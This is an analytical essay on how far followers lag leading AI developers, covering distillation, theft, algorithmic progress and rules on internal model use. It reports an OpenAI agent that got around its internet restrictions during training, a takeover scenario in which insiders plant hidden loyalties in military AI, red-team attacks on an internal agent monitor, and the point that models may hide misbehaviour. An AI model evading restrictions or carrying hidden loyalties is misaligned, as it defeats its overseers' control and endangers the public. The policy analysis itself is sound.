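A route narrows the gap only if it helps followers more than leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) applies this test to developers with about a tenth of the leaders' compute. If a trick helps both sides equally, the tenfold gap remains. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined.

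### Papers, people and rumours

A developer can withhold a model and still publish the methods behind it, but a company that wants to protect its lead will probably withhold both. Rivals can sometimes reproduce most of a model's performance from an outline of its methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months and before DeepMind had published the details. The team's version scored about 80% on a standard measure, against 90% for the original, and used roughly half the computation. But leaders can also learn from published papers and from any open-weight models their followers release.

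Staff who change employers take their knowledge of methods with them, and withholding a model does not prevent this. Researchers move in both directions, however. Some have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral AI, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for purchasing power, so the leading developers may well gain more knowledge from these moves than they lose.

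Sometimes a rival only needs to know that a technique works to reproduce it. Epoch AI compares this to the first four-minute mile, which encouraged other runners by showing that it was possible. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and several other developers built their own within months. Epoch AI has also heard, though only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced the technique about two weeks after OpenAI announced it.

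Withholding slows this route only if the developer also keeps quiet, which companies seem to find hard. Anthropic, for example, published test results for Mythos Preview while declining to sell it to the public. Field and colleagues interviewed researchers, some of whom mentioned a culture of boasting as one reason to expect capabilities to spread.

Even a rival that learns the full method immediately has to train a model with it. Epoch AI supposes that this takes about three months, during which the leader keeps advancing. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, so copying has evidently not removed their need to do research.

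### Training on a leader's outputs

Withholding a model blocks distillation more directly than it blocks any other route to catching up, because nobody can train on the outputs of a model they cannot use. To distil a model, a follower sends it many prompts, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This works with any model on sale, so if a leader withholds its best model, followers can still distil its second best.

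Distillation needs surprisingly little data. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples of some 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens, to pass on its R1 model's reasoning ability to smaller models. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of distilling Claude through at least 10 million exchanges. At 10,000 tokens each, that would be 100 billion tokens. Even at the $40 per million tokens that Anthropic's partners pay for Mythos 5.2's output, all of them would cost only $4 million.

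Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by several times, but less than tenfold. A fourfold saving would shrink a tenfold compute disadvantage to 2.5-fold. The evidence is patchy, and the savings vary enormously between benchmarks. Distillation also transfers less ability to smaller models. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics contest, while a model with 32 billion parameters distilled from it scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

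A follower will find it harder to copy skills that the leader's model learned through its own trial and error. To match those skills, the follower probably needs its own training environments and the chips to run them. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a post about the model that Z.ai announced in August 2026, argues that distillation is not the main reason Chinese developers keep up. Z.ai started from the same base model as its previous release and says that it only scaled up the later stages of training, using more environments, more varied tasks and more compute. According to the post, American data companies also sell to Chinese developers, who may therefore be training on many of the same environments as the leaders.

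Epoch AI, by contrast, finds distillation the most convincing of the explanations it considers. The disagreement matters because withholding a model prevents outsiders from distilling it but doesn't stop the trade in training environments. Z.ai's account supports Interconnects' view, but a company that had copied a competitor's outputs would have little reason to admit it.

### Theft

Only theft gives a rival the withheld model itself. Withholding a model doesn't prevent theft, and it gives thieves a stronger motive because they can't buy access to it. But withholding may also make theft harder if fewer people and data centres handle the model.

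Stolen weights give the thief one model that can help with research, but the thief needs chips to run it, and it will fall behind as the leader trains better ones. Stolen code and records of experiments could be more useful, because they would help with every later model. Past lags are a poor guide to this risk, since a single theft could remove most of a lead overnight.

### Repeating a result with less compute

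Followers also gain by waiting, because algorithmic progress keeps reducing the compute they need to match a given model. They can benefit from this without access to the leader's model, so withholding it does not prevent them from catching up this way.

Suppose the compute needed falls by a factor of *g* each year. A follower with 1/*k* of the compute that the leader used can then match the leader's model after

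years = ln(k) / ln(g)

Estimates of *g* differ widely. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts it at 16 to 60 for models from 2023 to 2025. It compares this with a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, which found about 3 for 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three other estimates, all between about 3 and 4. Epoch AI thinks the factor is several, possibly ten or more, and warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold.

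For a follower with a tenth of the compute, the choice makes a big difference:

| Yearly fall in compute needed (*g*) | Time to match the leader's model |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months |
| 10 times | 12 months |
| 16 times | 10 months |
| 60 times | 7 months |

The times would be shorter if the follower's compute were growing. If it tripled every year, the 25 months in the first row would fall to about 13.

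MIRI's range is higher partly because it includes post-training, whereas Ho and colleagues focused on the main training run that comes before it. MIRI also fitted its trend to the most compute-efficient models of each period. A follower that had distilled a stronger model would look very efficient, because the compute used to train the stronger model isn't counted. Some of the 16 to 60 may therefore depend on access to stronger models, which a leader could withdraw. A developer that tuned its model to the benchmarks would also look efficient.

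All these figures measure how fast the training compute needed to match an existing result falls, so they can't show how quickly a follower could overtake the leader. They also leave out the compute a follower uses for experiments before training.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers most often measure how quickly outsiders catch up by comparing open-weight models with the best closed ones. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months, or about 7 points on its index, between January 2023 and October 2025. For January to late May 2026, it found a lag of four months, or 8 points.

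Epoch AI computes the lag for each day in the period and averages the results. For each day, it finds the best open-weight model available, then counts the days since the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that open model. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculates them many times from randomly resampled test results, and treats an open model as level with an older leader if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.

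That is a lenient test. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 151.6 in April 2026, below the 153.5 that Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. By score alone, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. But both scores have margins of error of several points, so it might still count as having caught up with Gemini 3 Pro, or even with later models. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. At 15 points a year, the 8-point gap is about 6.4 months of progress, which is closer to the stricter figure.

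The lag also depends on when it is measured. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on a different index. That is the lag on the day of release, when it is shortest. If no better open model appears for two months, the lag grows to 5.4 months.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that, in tests of hacking skill, the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, open models had lagged by six to ten months. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro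 did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking even when new, so V4-Pro must have been more than seven months behind the frontier on that task.

AISI warns that its results do not cover other capabilities or predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. It considers the network attacks weaker evidence than the short tasks because it had fewer of them. Still, long tasks are more like research, so a longer lag on them would matter if it were confirmed.

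### Why equal scores can mislead

How close GLM-5.3 appears to the closed frontier depends heavily on the test. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, and beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Yet Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it six to seven months behind the closed frontier on an index of hacking skills. Fable 5's safeguards against hacking may have lowered its CyberGym score.

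Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see. It thinks the developers of open models may put more effort into raising public scores. Interconnects agrees that Z.ai probably cares slightly more about benchmarks than OpenAI or Anthropic do, partly because the scores affect its share price, but regards GLM-5.3's scores as genuine. It expects the model to be narrower than its American competitors. That may not matter much for AI research, because coding was one of Z.ai's priorities.

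Open-weight models are also only a rough stand-in for all followers. Alibaba, for example, releases most of its models openly but keeps its best ones closed, so estimates based only on open models can exaggerate how far behind Chinese developers are.

### Counting from when the leader had the model

All these lags start when the leader releases a model. To find out how far a follower is behind the leader's own researchers, we have to add the time for which the leader used the model privately, and subtract any time for which the follower did the same:

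full lag = public lag + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release

Anthropic's staff had a Mythos-class model at least 15 weeks, or 3.5 months, before the public got Fable 5. The full lag is seven months (3.5 + 4 − 0.5), assuming that the private and public models were equally capable, that an open model matches Fable 5 four months after its release, and that the follower finishes its own model two weeks before releasing it. With Epoch AI's stricter public lag of six months instead of four, the full lag is nine months.

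Followers usually release their models soon after finishing them, though not immediately. Interconnects estimates that Z.ai releases its models within days of finishing them, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. But Axios reports that Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners and planned to publish the weights about two weeks after the announcement.

OpenAI's o1 is an extreme case. DeepSeek released R1, which was comparable on some benchmarks, about four months after o1. But according to Buck and Anders's Redwood Research blog post *How useful is the information you get*, OpenAI had been working on the technique, under the name Q*, since at least November 2023. Counting from then, DeepSeek was 14 months behind. The early version was presumably weaker than the o1 that OpenAI released, so the true lag is somewhere between four and 14 months.

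The sum becomes less reliable when a leader changes how long it withholds its models, because a follower may or may not depend on their release. One follower might work independently and always reach the leader's level seven months after the leader did. Another might rely on distillation and always get there four months after the leader releases its model.

| Leader releases after | Independent follower: public lag | Independent follower: full lag | Distilling follower: public lag | Distilling follower: full lag |
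|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6 months | 7 months | 4 months | 5 months |
| 3 months | 4 months | 7 months | 4 months | 7 months |
| 6 months | 1 month | 7 months | 4 months | 10 months |

If the leader withholds a model for three months, the two followers appear equally far behind. If it withholds the model for six months instead, its lead over the follower that distils grows by three months. Its lead over the independent follower doesn't change, although that follower now matches the model only a month after its public release. Most real followers probably combine distillation with independent work.

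The public lag can therefore narrow because leaders are withholding models for longer, even if followers haven't sped up. Withholding probably doesn't explain the shorter lags that AISI found in 2026, because the closed models it used for comparison came out before Anthropic began withholding Mythos Preview. But withholding could distort later figures.

### How much earlier insiders know things

Buck and Anders tried to measure the insiders' lead in information. Buck, who works outside the companies but often talks to their staff, asked how far into the future he would have to see to learn as much as he would by taking a job at one of them. He guessed 2.5 months, and the median guess among the company employees he asked was similar.

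He thinks the lead is short because companies have few lasting secrets. Rumours travel between them, and open-weight models reveal a good deal about how developers train their systems. Companies had also begun to release models faster than they did at the time of GPT-4.

Buck's estimate is about information that helps make AI safe, so it is narrower than an estimate of how far behind a rival is. He ranks algorithms and model design, which a rival would care about most, as the least important part of that information. He also set aside the advantage of using the newest models for research. He is unusually well connected, so most outsiders probably learn things later than he does.

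Buck and Anders add that open models may make followers' methods look better than they are, because a developer may have reached its score partly by distilling a stronger model. Such a developer would fall further behind if leaders stopped releasing models for it to learn from.

They expect the information lead to shrink in the near term as competition pushes companies to release models sooner. The lead could then grow again if one company's AI sped up its research so much that the company no longer felt pressure to release.

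### Doing research with older models

Outsiders can use released models to speed up their own research, which offsets part of the leader's gain. Suppose insiders' gain (uplift minus one) again doubles every six months, outsiders use models that are six months behind, and both groups are equally skilled and have enough chips.

| Insiders' uplift | Outsiders' uplift | Insiders' advantage |
|---|---|---|
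| 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 times |
| 3 | 2 | 1.5 times |
| 5 | 3 | 1.67 times |

With a six-month lag and a six-month doubling time, the insiders' advantage never exceeds a factor of 2, however large the uplift becomes. In general, the limit is 2 raised to the power of the lag divided by the doubling time, so if withholding stretched the lag to twelve months, the limit would rise to 4. Outsiders' tools therefore cancel much of the leader's gain when the lag is short, but much less when it is long.

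Some evidence suggests that open models are already useful for AI research. Interconnects reports that AI researchers were still using GLM-5.2 weeks after its release, some of them on their own clusters, because it was fast and its developer could not change it without warning. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) says that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast, whereas nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1. Anthropic blocks some requests to use Fable 5 for AI research, but leading developers can't stop anyone from using an open model for it.

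Open models can be much cheaper too. In AISI's tests, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An outsider could make 71 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra runs help when a program can pick out one that worked, but not when every run fails at the same step or a person has to read them all.

The weakest part of the calculation is its assumption that there are enough chips. In April 2026, Epoch AI described the leaders' gains from running more of the best AI for their own research as "maybe noticeable but not game-changing". It expects those gains to grow within a few years, and thinks the capability gap could then widen even if the compute gap stayed the same.

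Withholding a model may also slow the leader's research. Interconnects points out that if developers need data from users to improve their models, those that release sooner will collect it sooner. A leader that keeps a model private learns only from its own staff's use of it.

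## Do rules on release also reach a developer's internal use?

A government or a developer's own safety policy sometimes delays a model's release longer than the developer would like. Suppose a regulator requires three more months of testing before a developer may sell a new model. If the rule covers only sales, the developer's staff can use the model for research during those months while customers and smaller rivals wait. The rule protects the public from the model, but it also lengthens the access gap by three months.

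Companies' own precautions can also be lighter for internal use than for public release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test Mythos Preview for misaligned behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Ordinary customers waited at least fifteen weeks for a model of that class. Some difference is reasonable, because a company can watch its employees more closely than the public. But Kwon and Casper point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that a company's decisions about internal use, which no outsider sees, affect which models reach the public and when.

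### From unseen progress to unchecked power

*AI Behind Closed Doors* describes how this freedom could end in a seizure of power. In its hypothetical scenario, a company automates its research and improves its models mainly through better software, so outsiders see no unusual chip purchases. AI takes over most of the company's work, and the company outcompetes businesses that rely on people. Governments may then depend on its models, or a few insiders may use them to stage a coup. To do so, an executive and some trusted researchers with unrestricted access could plant hidden loyalties in military systems, hack automated weapons or secretly develop new ones.

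Some of these steps need a large and lasting lead, but others don't need any. For example, progress can go unseen whenever a company keeps quiet about it. Progress is harder to hide if compute limits research, because the company then has to build data centres that outsiders can see. Secrecy is also less useful when the lead is small, because a rival's public model shows roughly what the leaders can do.

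Economic dominance takes years, so it requires a lasting lead over ordinary businesses, but not necessarily over other AI companies. Apollo itself allows for a small number of "superstar" firms. Competition between them would limit each one's power, and a government with several good suppliers would depend less on any of them.

Hacking into another country's weapons, or one's own government's, requires a large advantage over the defenders, but perhaps only for a few weeks. Turning an industrial advantage into superior military force would take much longer. Exploiting hidden loyalties in a model does not require a large or lasting lead. If an army has already installed a company's model, insiders could exploit those loyalties even if five rivals sold equally good models. This danger would remain even if the argument about compounding were wrong or the leader's advantage shrank.

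### What American law covers

Kwon and Casper compared the main laws on frontier AI as they stood in January 2026. They found that the laws' scope is unclear, that assessments cannot keep up with changing models, and that regulators cannot see what companies are running. California's SB 53 took effect that month. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

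| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Public report on a new model | Only on release | Only on release |
| Risks from internal use | Confidential summary every quarter | Confidential summary every quarter |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
| Finding the companies covered | No register | Developers must register |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes, for staff who handle serious risks | None |

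Both laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, but they also require large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of internal use. Developers must review those assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, a term neither law defines. If ten researchers use a model to run thousands of agents, a developer could argue that this is still a small experiment.

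A developer also decides which changes to a model are big enough to report. It might train an internal model a little further every day and give it new tools every week. No single change would seem important, but by March the model could be far more capable than the one the developer assessed in January. Quarterly summaries cover some of this, but at the rate Anthropic was finishing models in 2026, a summary could easily describe a model that staff had already replaced.

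The summaries do not have to include test data, and neither law gives regulators an independent way to check them. New York's register will list the companies the law covers, but not the models they use internally.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a proposed federal law, most clearly shows how rules can be stricter for released models than for internal ones. Developers would have to hand over code and model weights on request, but the ban on non-compliant deployment would apply only to models that leave the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper note that a company could break the disclosure rule undetected for years, as long as it didn't release the model.

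A developer that complied fully with these laws would still keep its research advantage, because the laws require developers to manage catastrophic risks but not to share their tools or slow their research.

### The open question in Europe

The EU's AI Act might cover internal use more fully, but Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, calls this an open question. The Act applies to a company that puts an AI system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". It would therefore seem to cover a research agent that Anthropic gave to staff in Europe.

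The Act's duties for the most powerful AI apply to general-purpose models, which it covers only once a company places them on the market. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, which Pistillo co-wrote, mistakenly treated putting a model into service as enough for the Act to apply.

In a later analysis, Pistillo reaches the same result another way. Under Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, a model counts as being on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A model that does research needs files, tools and computing power, so it will nearly always be part of a system.

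But the same recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. If Claude leads a quarter of Anthropic's research, Anthropic could hardly call that work inessential to its products. A company that sold nothing until it had built superintelligence would have a better claim to the exception, so the law might constrain the most secretive developer least.

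The Act also exempts AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly, because the Act treats research aimed at products separately. To define its boundary, he draws on EU chemicals law, where scientific research means controlled work with less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, training a small, deliberately flawed model to study deception would be exempt, while using a model to make better use of the company's chips would not. Pistillo recognises that the analogy works poorly for size, since scientific projects can be as large as the Large Hadron Collider. Research is also hard to classify by purpose, because a discovery about how models work may later improve a product.

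Kwon and Casper are more confident that the Act covers most internal models, although they rely on an earlier version of Pistillo's analysis. They also say regulators would mainly get a high-level safety framework for such models, because developers owe a detailed report only when they place a model on the market. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, the detailed report should be due too.

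The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2026, so it could settle whether they cover a developer's internal use. The parts of the Act that the EU postponed that summer set separate duties for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants.

### Making the advantage visible

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report on internal models every 90 days, or sooner if the way they use the models changes significantly. The reports would cover how these models differ from public ones, how long they work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The proposal also covers public models that staff use for sensitive work, so a developer could not avoid reporting by releasing a model.

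Chan and colleagues suggest that governments also collect figures on how companies divide their compute and how they split their research budgets between capital and labour. To protect secrets, governments could collect some of these figures as industry-wide totals. Totals would show whether AI research was speeding up, but not whether one company was getting further ahead of the others. For example, an average speed-up of two could mean that three companies had each doubled their pace, or that one had quadrupled its pace and the other two had not changed.

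Confidential reports don't change the leader's advantage. Published figures could reduce it slightly by showing rivals which investments pay off, but they could also make the race worse. Charnock and colleagues warn that if one company visibly moved compute into internal research, its competitors might feel they had to do the same.

The reports would also be hard to verify. Charnock and colleagues think developers have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could later expose them. That seems optimistic, since the record could expose them only if someone finds out what really happened. A statement can also be true but uninformative, like Anthropic's public claim in August that AI had not yet doubled its pace.

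Outside evaluators can check such claims. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the first risk assessment across several companies. Pistillo cites the assessment's finding that the internal frontier was about two months ahead of the public one on average. Evaluators can also improve safety. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

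In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies permanently. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. These are voluntary commitments, whereas American nuclear inspectors work on site with a regulator's authority. A company that can choose its evaluator and redact the findings, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment, keeps considerable control over what the public learns. Evaluators may also take secrets to a later employer, though that is less risky than publishing the same details.

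### Taking some of it away

A limit on internal use reduces the advantage directly. If a developer may not use a certain model for research, its loss, measured at its current pace, is

months of progress lost = months of the ban × (1 − 1/m)

where *m* is how many times faster research goes with the model than with whatever staff use instead. If staff had to work without any AI, and AI had been making progress 1.67 times as fast, a three-month ban would cost 1.2 months. If they could switch to a public model that was almost as good, and *m* was 1.1, the ban would cost about eight days. Stopping all research would cost the full three months.

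OpenAI's pause in September 2026 went beyond release to internal use. After an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions, the company said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported. An agent cannot run experiments without tools, so this should have stopped most autonomous research by those models. Staff could presumably still use weaker ones. The pause also had a drawback for safety, because it covered evaluations that might have revealed further problems. OpenAI set its own condition for resuming training, which was that it had to be confident in its additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press.

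A government could instead issue permits, as it does for some products not yet on sale. *AI Behind Closed Doors* gives the example of new chemicals in the US, which a company may test-market within set limits on the quantity and the number of people exposed. A permit for an AI model could cap how much computation the model uses for research. Kwon and Casper think such a cap would be hard to game but might not reflect the danger, since an efficient model can do a lot with little computation. They also consider rules that apply whenever a company relies on a model for important work. Those would match the risk better, but regulators would have to trust the company's description of the work.

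The choice of penalty also affects the access gap. Kwon and Casper mention blocking a company's releases until its internal use complies with the rules. On its own, that would lengthen the gap, because staff could keep using the model while customers waited. A fine would not have this side effect.

Supervised access would let approved outsiders use a withheld model on the developer's computers, with a record of everything they did. Whether this narrowed the developer's lead would depend on who was approved. Safety researchers could benefit from the model without helping rivals catch up. Letting rivals use it for their own research would reduce the lead much more, but would also spread dangerous abilities and let rivals collect outputs for distillation. Governments' testing bodies already have a limited form of access. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American testers non-public versions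 of their safeguards. The testers found ways around them, and the companies used those findings to strengthen the safeguards.

### The case for leaving internal use free

Developers often have to use a dangerous model to learn how to defend against it. Safety researchers need versions that don't refuse requests, and they sometimes deliberately train models to misbehave. Requiring the same approval for each experiment as for a public launch would slow this work and give security teams less time to fix software flaws before attackers had equally good models. Kwon and Casper, who favour more oversight, accept that badly drawn rules could discourage useful research. Limits that applied to only some developers would also help the others catch up, including any that took fewer precautions.

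This is a good case for protecting safety and defensive work, but developers also use internal models to make the next model more capable. Chan and colleagues think safety research may be harder to speed up, because its results are harder to measure and models may hide their misbehaviour. If AI doubled the pace of capabilities research but made safety research only 1.3 times as fast, unrestricted use would leave safety further behind. A model kept in-house can also affect people outside the company, as happened in July 2026 to people whose data was on Hugging Face's servers.

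An exemption for safety work would be hard to police because the same agent can improve both monitoring tools and training methods. A developer that wanted the exemption could log what its agents worked on and let an outside evaluator check a random sample of the entries.
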